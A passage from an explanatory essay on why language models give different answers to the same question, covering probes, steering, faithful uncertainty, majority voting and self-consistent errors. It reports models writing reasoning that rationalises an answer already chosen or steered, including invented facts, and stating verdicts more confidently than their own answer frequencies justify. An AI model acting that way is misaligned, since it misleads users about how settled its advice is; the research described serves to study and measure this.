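| Whether a conclusion follows from premises | 0.69–0.88 | +9.7 points |

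The probe's AUC was above 0.9 on most tasks. It was lowest on logic, where written reasoning improved accuracy most. That makes sense, since a probe can't detect an answer the model hasn't computed yet.

An AUC near 1 also implies that the model gives most of the questions the same verdict on nearly every run. The activations at the end of the prompt depend only on the prompt, so apart from rounding they are the same every time somebody asks the identical question. A probe can use them to detect which verdict the model tends to give, but not to predict how a particular run will turn out, so its AUC would be lower if verdicts often changed between runs.

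The researchers tested whether the direction affects the answer by adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model wrote, a method called steering. Steering flipped many answers, usually far more than an equally large push in a random direction. The written reasoning often changed to support the new answer. One steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and concluded that a sentence about him was plausible. In other cases the reasoning stayed correct but the conclusion contradicted it. For example, a model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

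Cox and colleagues acknowledge that some of the flips may come from steering the answer word directly, since they steered at every token, including the final answer. Reasoning can also override the early lean. When the researchers replaced the correct reasoning about anachronisms with reasoning for the opposite answer, each of the five models changed its answer in more than half of the cases.

Models can also lean toward an action before they start to reason. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how models decide whether to call a tool, such as a search engine or a music player's volume control. They tested two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of requests. A probe predicted the decision before the first token of reasoning, with an AUROC above 0.9 for all four pairings of model and request set and above 0.95 for three.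 Steering flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the requests.

When steering flipped a decision, the model often justified the new decision in its reasoning. Asked to play "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't. After steering, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. As a check, the researchers also steered with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task, and no decisions flipped.

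### When reasoning still changes the answer

Written reasoning may still help determine the answer. Cox and colleagues repeated their test on GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The probes did worse on every task except anachronisms, and steering had barely more effect than a random push. The researchers suspect that such models work out more of the answer during the reasoning.

How early a model settles on its answer seems to depend on the difficulty of the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) stopped two large reasoning models partway through their reasoning and used probes and forced replies to check what answer they would give. On questions that mostly require recall, the eventual answer was available very early, well before another model could infer it from the written reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy started near chance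 and rose as the reasoning went on. On these harder questions, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning kept up with its internal state, while GPT-OSS 120B's internal state was still somewhat ahead of its written reasoning.

When the answer does form during reasoning, it often forms abruptly. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut chains of reasoning after each sentence and made the model answer. They kept only chains in which reasoning made a clear difference. The model usually went from no firm answer to its final one in a single sentence, which on average came nearer the middle of the chain than the end. Google's Gemma 4 model often settled after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43% to 68%.

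The text after the deciding sentence rarely changes the answer, though it often looks like careful checking. Scalena and colleagues altered a fifth of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's solutions to competition mathematics. The answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when the changes came after the deciding sentence, and in 61% when they came before it. The phrase "let me double-check" is therefore not evidence that the verdict was still open.

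Separate runs on the same problem tended to pass through the same intermediate guesses. This may partly explain why longer reasoning makes verdicts steadier, even though it gives the decoder more chances to take a different path.

Other tests disagree about how early the answer forms. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-4B's predicted answer changed during the reasoning in only 32% of queries, and that the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. But *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026), which used puzzles with several valid solutions, found that commitment to an answer built up over much of the reasoning, which included a step where the model first tried out a value, as in "Suppose E4 = V2". In medicine, *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) tested a model trained on another model's reasoning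 and ruled out the simple explanation that it chose an exam option first and then wrote a justification.

So reasoning before answering should help most on questions that need several steps, such as tracing a chain of flights or applying a legal test. It should help less where the model already strongly associates the question with an answer. The ibuprofen question may be partly of this kind, since the two drugs and their interaction are so familiar.

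### Walk or drive?

A strong association can also be wrong. In the car-wash question, a user who wants to wash a car is 100 metres from the car wash and asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Models tend to recommend walking because the distance is short.

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 this question 20 times under each of several prompts. With no special instructions, the model never answered correctly. When the prompt told it to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result, it was right 85% of the time. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), used the same short prompt with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was right in all 100 runs.

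Jo then put those instructions inside a real interview-coaching product's prompt, which was more than 60 lines long and also included the instruction "Lead with specifics". Accuracy fell to 0 out of 20 with one user profile and 6 out of 20 with another. In a separate manual trial, a reply began "Short answer: Walk." but, after reasoning that the car had to be there, ended with advice to drive. Jo blames the pressure to state a conclusion first, which is plausible, but the long prompt differed from the short one in many ways, and Jo did not test the order of answer and reasoning on its own.

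*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) reports the largest test, in which Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model, answered the question 210 times under five prompts. Its reasoning mode was on in half of the runs. It said "walk" 194 times, gave the correct answer, "drive", 10 times, and made no clear recommendation in the other 6. Reasoning mode barely helped, although 9 of the 10 correct replies came from it. The format that had helped Claude did not help Qwen3-8B, which said "walk" in every run with that format.

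Jo also tried to detect the answer before the model wrote it, using another language model trained to answer questions about activations. Just before the recommendation, this tool reported "walk" in 15 of 22 replies, compared with 17% of readings on unrelated text. It did so even in 5 of the 6 replies that went on to say "drive", which would fit a model that started out strongly favoring "walk" and occasionally changed its answer through reasoning. This is weak evidence, because the sample is tiny and the tool's success depended heavily on how Jo phrased the question. The model may also never have taken the car into account, in which case it was solving the wrong problem rather than deciding too early.

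Larger models make this mistake too. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built 1,145 questions in which tempting details, often numbers, distract from a basic obstacle. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided the trap in 54.8% of them and GPT-5.5 in 45.5%, the two best results among the 12 models tested. The researchers selected questions that made models fail, so these rates don't apply to everyday use. Newer models have also replaced both. Without the misleading framing, models often produced the relevant common sense, much as GPT-4 had recognised its own false factors.

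### Reversals and hidden doubt

If a reply opens with its verdict, the verdict changes from run to run when "yes" and "no" are almost equally likely as the first token, and the model defends whichever answer it gave. The verdict repeats when one answer is much more likely, even if the model has information that points the other way.

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, gave trivia questions to nine open models and looked at the probabilities for the first token of each answer. In 16% to 47% of the wrong answers, at least a fifth of the probability was on tokens that could begin the correct answer. This percentage rose with model size.

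Those figures probably overstate the problem. If the right answer is Adam Smith and the model outputs Adam Levine, the probability of "Adam" counts towards the right answer even though "Adam" fits both. A stricter count included only cases where the model's first token could not begin the correct answer. These cases made up about 3% to 10% of the wrong answers, again with higher rates in the larger models.

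Among these stricter cases, the wrong first token had an average probability of 0.31 in the smallest Qwen assistant and 0.57 in the largest. In versions without instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, it was about 0.30 regardless of size. So tuning can make a wrong opening more probable, and therefore more repeatable, without making it more correct. The questions had short factual answers rather than yes-or-no ones, but a high probability on "Yes" could hide doubt in the same way.

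Whether a reply answers before it reasons is therefore a separate problem from whether its answer stays the same when the question is repeated. On the car-wash question, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the long prompt was consistently wrong for one user profile and gave inconsistent answers for another. With the short prompt that put reasoning first, Sonnet was consistently right and Qwen3-8B was consistently wrong.

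Moving the verdict to the end of the reply gives the model a chance to work it out first, but the developer still has to resample to learn whether the model would give the same verdict again. Resampling would reveal answers that waver, but it would miss Qwen's "walk", which is close to a self-consistent error, a wrong answer that the model gives on every sample. Zhang and colleagues suggested in 2023 that training could encourage a model to retract a bad opening, but a retraction helps only if the user reads past the first word.

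## Is it wrong to give an answer that chance decided?

Suppose a developer asks the assistant the ibuprofen question several hundred times and it answers yes 55% of the time. Out of every hundred people who ask, about 55 will read that the combination is safe and 45 that it isn't, and none of them will learn how close the split was. Each gets a firm answer when the assistant could easily have given the opposite one, which looks dishonest. People in the same position also get opposite advice, which looks unfair.

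### What a flat "yes" conveys

When a pharmacist says "yes, that's safe", the customer assumes that the pharmacist has a view and would stand by it. A customer who learned that the pharmacist had chosen the answer at random would feel deceived, even if it was right. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) similarly argue in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* that a model equally likely to give two contradictory answers should not state one decisively and leave out the other.

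They turn this standard into a score for a response *R* to a question *Q*. The response contains a set of assertions, 𝒜(*R*). Each assertion *A* has a decisiveness, dec(*A*), which is the probability a reader would give to *A* being true, judging only by the response. It also has a confidence, conf(*A*), which comes from resampling the question *k* times (20 in their tests):

conf(*A*) = 1 − (number of resampled answers that contradict *A*) / *k*

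faithfulness(*R*; *Q*) = 1 − the average of |dec(*A*) − conf(*A*)| over all assertions *A* in 𝒜(*R*)

The score is 1 when the wording of every assertion matches the model's confidence in it. It falls if the model flatly asserts something it would often reverse or hedges something it would always repeat. This match between wording and repeatability is called faithful uncertainty. A flat "yes" has a decisiveness of 1 if readers take it as certain, so it scores 0.55 when *p* = 0.55. "It's close, but slightly more likely safe than not" would score 1 if readers took it to mean about 55%.

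Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) write in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that "I am confident" should mean the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" that it might well contradict itself. They regard this as a form of honesty, and think it is easier to achieve than being right because the model only has to match its words to its own internal state. If a model is confident but wrong, they call the error an honest mistake.

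The models tested in 2024 fell far short of this standard. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three Gemini models, all since replaced, never hedged unless the prompt asked them to. They got 0.52 to 0.57 on a version of the score that weights every confidence level equally, where a model that always sounded certain would get 0.5. Asking them to express uncertainty raised the best result to 0.70, but the hedges were only weakly related to the model's confidence.

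Because the score averages over assertions, an explanation can raise the score of a reply whose verdict is uncertain. For example, a reply about ibuprofen would score 0.955 if it flatly stated a verdict with a confidence of 0.55 and nine background facts that the model would always repeat. The 2024 tests didn't have this problem because they used short answers with a single assertion, but anyone scoring medical or legal replies should score the verdict separately.

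The score also doesn't measure what the user wants to know. The person with the headache is asking whether the medicines are safe together, not whether the assistant would repeat its answer. A model might say "yes" in 99% of runs on a certain kind of question and be right on only 70% of those questions. Faithful uncertainty would permit a firm "yes", but calibration would require something like "probably".

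### Is a sampling frequency a belief?

The complaint about honesty treats a model at *p* = 0.55 as having no view, which assumes that *p* measures how strongly the model believes something. Keeling and Street (2024) question that assumption in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. They conclude that it is plausible but unproven that models have credences, which are degrees of belief that help to explain behaviour, as a person's beliefs do. They also conclude that the usual methods might fail to measure credences even if models have them.

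One difficulty with resampling is that the settings change the result. Lowering the temperature makes the more common answer even more common, but it doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't strengthen a belief stored in them. Another common setting, top-*p* sampling, restricts the decoder to the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 0.6 and a one-word "yes" has a probability of 0.70, "yes" is the only token in the set, and the model gives that answer every time.

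To get round this, Keeling and Street suggest sampling at the temperature used in training, typically 1, without excluding any tokens, so that the frequencies reflect the probabilities the model learned. That seems the best available choice, but it works less well for assistants than for plain text predictors, because companies train assistants further after they have learned to predict text. Yona and colleagues cite growing evidence that this later training makes models overconfident.

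Even with the right settings, Keeling and Street find no account of why how often a model gives an answer should track its belief. They see a further problem in rewording, which can change the probabilities while the fact in question stays the same. Probes can use a model's activations to predict better than chance whether a statement is true, so the model has some information about truth, but that information needn't be a degree of belief.

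If models have no beliefs, a flat "yes" at *p* = 0.99 doesn't express a view either, so the complaint would apply to every answer a model gives. But the complaint can be made without mentioning belief. People who get a firm answer usually assume they wouldn't get the opposite one if they asked again. At *p* = 0.55 that assumption is false, as anyone can check by asking repeatedly and counting the answers. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme write that most lawyers, judges and clerks who use these tools assume they are deterministic, like most computer programs. They cite no survey, but the assumption is a natural one.

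On this view, giving an answer that chance decided is more like mislabeling a product than like lying. The developer can measure how often the model would reverse its answer, but the model has no such measurement when it writes a single reply. The responsibility therefore falls mainly on the developer.

### Opposite advice for the same case

The user told "no" about ibuprofen had asked the same question as the user told "yes". Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare language models to James Shull, a Virginia judge who tossed a coin in court, to show how seriously the law takes deciding by chance.

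When two parents could not agree on who would get the preferred part of a divided holiday visit with their child, Judge James Michael Shull considered their claims evenly balanced and tossed a coin. He later argued that he had wanted to encourage the parents to settle the matter themselves, and that neither had objected. The Supreme Court of Virginia removed him from office. Writing for the court in *Judicial Inquiry and Review Commission of Virginia v. James Michael Shull*, Keenan (2007) said that tossing a coin suggests that courts subject people to "games of chance" in serious matters, without regard to evidence or law.

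Shull's removal is weaker evidence about coin tosses than it first appears. The coin settled only holiday visits, not custody as a whole, and the removal rested on three violations in two cases. In the other case, Shull had twice required a woman without a lawyer to lower her trousers in the courtroom so that he could inspect a wound, and had telephoned a hospital about a disputed fact. Keenan called his conduct there "even more egregious". The court had to censure or remove him once it found a violation, so it might only have censured him for the coin toss alone.

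Keenan objected because the result did not depend on the evidence, not because another pair of parents might have got a different result. A language model differs from a coin because the facts in the prompt affect *p*. If the user mentions kidney disease, the yes-share for ibuprofen should fall sharply. In the split appeals, the legal expert found sound analysis in the models' contradictory answers on both sides. Still, if two users type the same words at *p* = 0.55 and get different answers, the difference is due only to chance. If the model wrote its verdict first and its reasons afterwards, the reasons don't explain why one user got "yes" and the other "no".

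Shull tossed the coin where the parents could see it, but that openness did not protect him. A court has to decide the case itself, on the evidence, and telling the parties that it has not done so does not correct that. An assistant giving advice leaves the decision to the user, so openness is more useful there. A user who learns that the answer was close can, for example, call a pharmacist before deciding.

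Software that classifies people raises a similar problem. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, studied COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether people will reoffend. They trained 101 classifiers of the same type, each on a different random resample of the same training data, and measured how often two of them agreed about a given person. If *B*₀ of the *B* classifiers predict one outcome and *B*₁ the other, the measure is

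1 − 2*B*₀*B*₁ / (*B*(*B* − 1))

This is one minus the chance that two different classifiers disagree. That chance is similar to the chance that two fresh runs of an assistant disagree, except that the classifiers' randomness comes from the training data rather than from drawing the reply.

About half of the people in the COMPAS test had agreement below 0.7, meaning the classifiers split more evenly than about 82 to 18. For nearly a quarter, the split was close to even. The prediction for those people depended on which resample the developer happened to train on, and a developer who trained only one classifier would not have known this.

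Cooper and colleagues propose abstaining when agreement is too low. They used a threshold of 0.75, which requires a split of about 85 to 15. On a census dataset used to predict income, the error rate was close to 40% on the withheld cases and 8% on the cases still answered, compared with 17% for single classifiers on all cases. Many of the arbitrary predictions would therefore also have been wrong. However, the same threshold would withhold almost half of the COMPAS predictions. A rule meant to prevent arbitrary treatment can also affect groups unequally. In the income data, the system abstained more often for men than for women, though they rarely saw such a difference elsewhere.

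### When experts disagree too

Some questions are so close that neither answer is a mistake. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme took their 500 appeals from a pool of about 13,000 suitable decisions since 1950 in which the judges split two to one. Each losing party would have won if it had drawn a second judge like the dissenter. The three models sided with the majority in only 46% to 54% of their runs, about the rate expected by chance, so it is hard to call either answer a plain error.

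It would be unreasonable to demand that an assistant find a single correct answer where good judges can't. But the 13,000 cases show different people disagreeing, not one judge ruling both ways on the same papers. They are also a count, not a rate, so we can't use them to compare how consistent judges and models are.

The comparison with judges supports the case for disclosure. When an appeals court splits, it publishes the vote, usually with the dissenting judge's reasons, so any lawyer who reads the decision can see that it was close. Similarly, Yona and colleagues point out that we trust doctors who reliably distinguish a diagnosis they are sure of from a hypothesis they are still testing. A patient who sees two doctors also expects two opinions, while someone who opens the same app twice has less reason to expect two answers.

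An assistant may be justified in giving either answer to a balanced question, but not in presenting that answer as settled. Sometimes a system has to choose anyway, as when triage software must put a patient in one queue. Even then, a random choice is seldom best, because one mistake would usually do more harm than the other.

### Could randomness be fairer?

Philosophers who study hiring and lending software make a more ambitious case for chance. If every employer buys software with the same badly designed screening rule, the rule can shut an applicant out of a whole industry instead of one job. Adding some randomness would spread the mistakes, so that an applicant rejected by one employer might be accepted by the next.

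*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) argues, drawing on the philosopher John Broome, that when several people have a claim to something only some of them can have, a lottery respects everyone's claim by giving each of them a chance. Always choosing the same candidates also prevents decision-makers from learning.

Broome's argument doesn't apply to advice, because advice isn't scarce. Giving one person the right answer about ibuprofen doesn't prevent the next person from getting it too. The worry about uniform mistakes is still relevant, though. If the truth is "no", an assistant that always says "yes" gives every user bad advice, while one that says "yes" with probability 0.55 misleads only about 55% of them.

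Sampling avoids misleading everybody at once, but it produces more errors overall. If a calibrated model has *p* = 0.60 on a large set of questions, "yes" is the right answer to 60% of them. An assistant that always gives the more common answer is wrong 40% of the time. One that samples is wrong when it draws "yes" and the truth is "no", or the reverse, which has a probability of 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.48. Sampling therefore produces eight more errors per hundred answers.

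That trade-off may be worthwhile in hiring, where repeated rejections fall on the same person and add up. It is harder to defend when each user faces a separate risk from one wrong answer. Telling users that the question is close would also spread the errors, because some of them would ask someone else.

### Making the answer repeat

A provider could stop the reversals even if the question stayed just as close. It could fix the random seed, so that everyone who asks the identical question gets the same answer. Or it could store the first reply and send it to everyone. At *p* = 0.60, there is a 40% chance that this stored reply is the less common answer.

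The system could also take a majority vote, for example by drawing 101 samples and reporting the more common verdict. It would then answer "yes" whenever at least 51 samples were "yes". At *p* = 0.60, the number of "yes" samples has a mean of 60.6 and a standard deviation of about 4.9. Since 51 is roughly two standard deviations below the mean, the majority is "yes" about 98% of the time.

| Yes-share *p* | A vote of 101 samples says "yes" | Two users disagree (one sample each) | Two users disagree (a separate vote for each) |
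|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.55 | 84% | 50% | 26% |
| 0.60 | 98% | 48% | 4% |
| 0.70 | over 99.9% | 42% | under 0.1% |

The vote is useful because it nearly always picks the more common answer when *p* is 0.60 or more, but it doesn't change *p*. At 0.60, about 40 of the 101 samples are still "no", and a user who sees only the winning verdict can't know that.

Cooper and colleagues likewise point out that a majority vote of their classifiers can't help when the classifiers are evenly split. They also tested voting before the check for disagreement, by replacing each single classifier with the majority vote of a group and measuring how often the groups agreed. The groups agreed more often and the system withheld answers in fewer cases, but on the income data the error rate among answered cases rose from 8% to 14%. That was still better than single classifiers, but some close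 cases had passed the check because voting made them look settled.

The same tricks can satisfy a literal reading of faithful uncertainty. A service with a fixed seed would give the same answer if asked again, so "I am confident" would meet that reading. Stated confidence is useful only if it is based on how much the model's own answers vary when sampled with fresh seeds, before any voting or caching.

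A provider could satisfy a rule against reversals by fixing the model's random seed, which would give everyone the same advice but leave them just as misinformed about how close the question was. A better rule would require the provider to make sure the user knows when the model's answers are nearly evenly split and the difference could affect what the user does. Either "about 60% of runs said yes" or "this is a close call" would be enough, even if chance decided the answer that came with it.

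### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish standards for how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consists mainly of direct instructions to the models, with a chain of command for resolving conflicts between those instructions. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a post by the blogger thezvi, lists the rules in an early 2025 version. In that version, "Express uncertainty" was a guideline, the weakest kind of rule, while "Do not lie" was a stronger, user-level rule. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a later update, on August 18, 2026, that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

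It is doubtful that a flat "yes" at *p* = 0.55 counts as a lie, since the model may have no belief for the answer to contradict. It is much easier to show that the answer fails to express uncertainty, but in the early 2025 version the rule about expressing uncertainty was weaker than the rule against lying.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which covers the company's general-access models, lists being calibrated, transparent and non-deceptive as parts of honesty, according to thezvi's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. The constitution also says that people need to be able to trust what AIs tell them "both about themselves and about the world". A flat "yes" about ibuprofen at *p* = 0.55 could mislead people about both how settled the medical question is and how consistently the model would give that answer.

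Neither "calibrated" nor "express uncertainty" specifies how close *p* must be to 0.5 before a plain "yes" breaks the rule. A plain "yes" surely breaks it when the yes-share is 0.55. At 0.85 it is harder to say, but a plain "yes" still seems too firm for a question about mixing medicines when about one run in seven would give the opposite answer.

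## If every sample agrees, is the answer right?

If an assistant says "yes" to the ibuprofen question in 11 runs out of 20, a developer can conclude very little from a single reply. If it says "yes" in all 20, the answer could still be wrong. Self-consistency relies on agreement as a sign that an answer is right. The method samples several replies, then either picks the majority answer or uses their agreement to measure confidence.

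Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed the method for reasoning problems. They gave a model a few worked examples, sampled 40 chains of reasoning for each question and took the most common final answer. They expected this to work because a hard problem usually has several valid routes to the right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong ones. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%. Accuracy was also higher where more of the samples agreed, so the researchers suggested treating low agreement as a sign of uncertainty.

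Choosing the most common answer across many samples can produce the right answer even when a model is usually wrong, as long as its errors are spread over different answers. If a model solves a problem in 40% of samples and divides the other 60% evenly among six wrong numbers, each wrong number gets only 10%, so the right answer is almost always the most common in a large set of samples. On a yes-or-no question, all 60% go to the same wrong answer, so it is usually the most common.

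### A vote of nine

Let *c* be the chance that a single sample is right. It equals the yes-share *p* if the true answer is "yes" and 1 − *p* if it is "no". The chance that a majority of nine samples is right is the sum of C(9, *k*) *c*ᵏ(1 − *c*)⁹⁻ᵏ for *k* from 5 to 9, where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* samples are right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the chance that the majority is right once the votes are in as 1/(1 + ((1 − *c*)/*c*)ᵈ), where *d* is the number of votes by which the winning side leads.

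| | Each sample is right 60% of the time | Each sample is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of nine is right | 73% | 27% |
| A 5–4 majority is right | 60% | 40% |
| A 9–0 vote is right | 97% | 3% |

A unanimous vote is almost certainly right in one column and almost certainly wrong in the other. You can't tell from the votes which column applies, because each margin is as likely in one column as in the other. A 9–0 vote, for instance, has about a 1% chance in each.

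More samples make the difference larger. *Odds Law* (2026) states the general rule, a version of Condorcet's jury theorem. If *c* is above one half, the majority of *n* samples is right with probability at least 1 − exp(−2*n*(*c* − ½)²). If *c* is below one half, that probability is at most exp(−2*n*(½ − *c*)²). At exactly one half, the votes carry no information about the answer.

You can't tell from a model's overall accuracy whether voting will help, because *c* varies from question to question. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) models this by giving each question its own chance of success, which is the same for every repeated call on that question. A model might get 80% of drug questions right overall but be right in only 5% of samples on one pair of medicines, and voting on that pair would make it wrong nearly every time.

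*Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves that when agents share a representation of the question, no statistic of their outputs can separate a right consensus from a wrong one, however many agents vote. Repeated samples from one model share a representation in this way, so a developer has to check the model against known answers to find out how often it is right.

When a question has more than two possible answers, a developer who knew that errors were spread across several wrong answers could infer from enough agreement that an answer is right. By the reasoning in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026), if no wrong answer ever accounts for more than a third of the wrong samples, any answer with more than a third of all the samples must be right. If a wrong answer can account for up to half of the wrong samples, the threshold is half of all the samples. A yes-or-no question has only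 one wrong answer, which accounts for all the wrong samples, so no level of agreement is enough. Errors cluster even when several wrong answers are possible. Where the most common answer was wrong, it typically accounted for about two-thirds to three-quarters of the wrong samples.

Voting can still help on yes-or-no questions if the model is right more often than not on most of them. Wang and colleagues used it to raise PaLM's accuracy from 75.3% to 81.6% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts. One question was whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous US Albany. Greedy decoding gave "yes", while sampled replies compared its population with that of Albany, New York, and gave "no". But on a task about tracking coin flips, voting raised the accuracy of a smaller model, UL2, only from 50.4% to 50.5%.

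### Semantic entropy and the errors it misses

Written replies rarely match word for word, so measuring their agreement means deciding which ones say the same thing. Semantic entropy does this by grouping replies by meaning. Farquhar and colleagues introduced it in 2024 as a sign of made-up statements, according to *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025). As *HalluScan* (2026) describes the method, a language model puts two replies in the same cluster if each implies the other. If cluster *k* contains a share *p*ₖ of the replies, the semantic entropy is

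*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

Semantic entropy is zero when all the replies mean the same thing, and it rises as they spread over more meanings. If only the verdict matters, replies to a yes-or-no question form at most two clusters. With natural logarithms, 14 "yes" and 6 "no" replies give 0.61, and an even split gives 0.69. On such a question, semantic entropy therefore contains the same information as a count of the votes.

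Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well semantic entropy finds errors in short answers to science and trivia questions. Whenever a model's greedy answer was wrong, they drew 15 more samples. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the greedy answer, and inconsistent otherwise. They then measured how well semantic entropy separated each kind of error from right answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, the AUROC was 0.88 for inconsistent errors and 0.46, slightly worse than chance, for self-consistent ones. Across four models and both sets of questions, it ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors and from 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones.

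The low scores follow largely from the definition, which selects wrong answers with no disagreement to detect. Methods that don't count votes also did worse, which is more informative. On the same science questions, the score for a classifier trained on Llama's activations fell from 0.92 to 0.79, and the score for asking the model whether its own answer was true fell from 0.76 to 0.63. So self-consistent errors also look more like right answers in the model's activations than other errors do.

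Tan and colleagues compared models of 3 to 72 billion parameters in the Qwen2.5 family and 1 to 70 billion in the Llama family, all now old. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. As models improve in this way, resampling can catch a smaller share of their remaining errors. The researchers did not establish the cause, but suggested common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training.

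More recent models also make consistent errors. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions. It reworded the questions, translated them and added irrelevant text instead of just repeating them. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) reports that the models answered about nine in ten questions correctly, and that 60% of their errors had a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1. That is about 6 consistent errors per 100 questions. If nearly all the right answers were consistent too, only about 6 in 96 consistent answers would be wrong. An accurate model's consistent answers are therefore mostly right, but checking for consistency would miss most of its errors.

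### Does the most consistent model get more right?

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared agreement with accuracy in 265,000 samples from three GPT-4.1 models. Fifty-three participants in a graduate course drew 50 samples per question on two hard tests, GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, the rank correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match.

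The largest model, GPT-4.1, was the most consistent on the science test, but it was no more accurate than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. Each entry in the results is one participant's 50 samples for one question. At least 80% of the samples agreed in 77% of GPT-4.1's entries, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those entries. For GPT-4.1 mini on the same questions, 62% of entries reached that level of agreement, and the majority answer was wrong in 36% of them.

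Ding cautions that the participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions, that some questions may have wrong answer keys, and that none of the GPT-4.1 models was trained to reason at length. In a repeat with recorded versions, GPT-4.1's answers again agreed more often than mini's, at the same accuracy, but 48 questions were too few to confirm the weaker correlation. In a rough check on three Claude models with ten samples per question, Opus 4.7's answers agreed most often, and it was wrong on 36% of its high-agreement questions, compared with 20% for Sonnet 4.6.

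Some of the agreement came from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, though both figures are uncertain because the sample was small. Both GPT models chose "D" only about 15% of the time, whichever answer was there. A lean towards "yes" could also produce agreement on a yes-or-no question, as ChatGPT's lean towards "true" may have done in the hypothesis study.

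A second model might catch some of these errors. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6% of cases. But those questions had many possible wrong answers. Ding found that on the four-option test, GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong option on 50% to 71% of the questions they both got wrong, compared with the 27% to 38% expected from how often each model chose each letter. On a yes-or-no question, two models that are both wrong always agree, so the second model helps only when it is right.

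Voting can lower accuracy on most questions and still raise the average. Bahuguna drew 64 samples for each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions from two small models. Compared with a single sample, voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B, but Qwen's average rose from 34.2% to 36.9% and Llama's from 27.3% to 31.3%. This can happen because a few large gains can outweigh many smaller losses. If a model gets a question right in 20% of samples, voting can lower its accuracy on that question by at most 20 points, but if it gets one right in 40% of samples and its errors are spread over several wrong answers, voting can raise its accuracy by 60 points.

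Qwen was right on 52.5% of the questions where at least three-quarters of its samples agreed, compared with 33.9% where fewer than half did. Llama's figures were 28.6% and 30.4%, so agreement was no help in judging whether its answers were right. Llama's accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so its results are weak evidence about stronger models.

Bahuguna also checked whether the probability of the answer letter could show which conflicting samples to trust. Qwen typically gave the letter it chose odds of at least 700 million to one over the nearest alternative, even in samples that disagreed with the majority. This fits the forking replies described earlier.

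### Reasoning on, reasoning off

Longer reasoning made verdicts steadier in Suzuki's tests, perhaps because the model was right more often or because its errors had become more alike. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one can't separate these explanations well, since the two usually differ in training and size too. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using Qwen3 models, which can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights. Althoubi drew eight samples per question on five tests.

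Althoubi's collision index is the probability that two wrong samples, drawn at random from the same question, give the same wrong answer. If *n* samples are wrong and *n*ₐ of them give the wrong answer *a*, the index is

*C* = Σ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

where the sum runs over all the wrong answers. If six samples are wrong, four saying 12 and two saying 15, the index is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1)/(6 × 5), or 0.47. Althoubi averaged it over the questions with at least two wrong samples.

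| Test | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | Qwen3-32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
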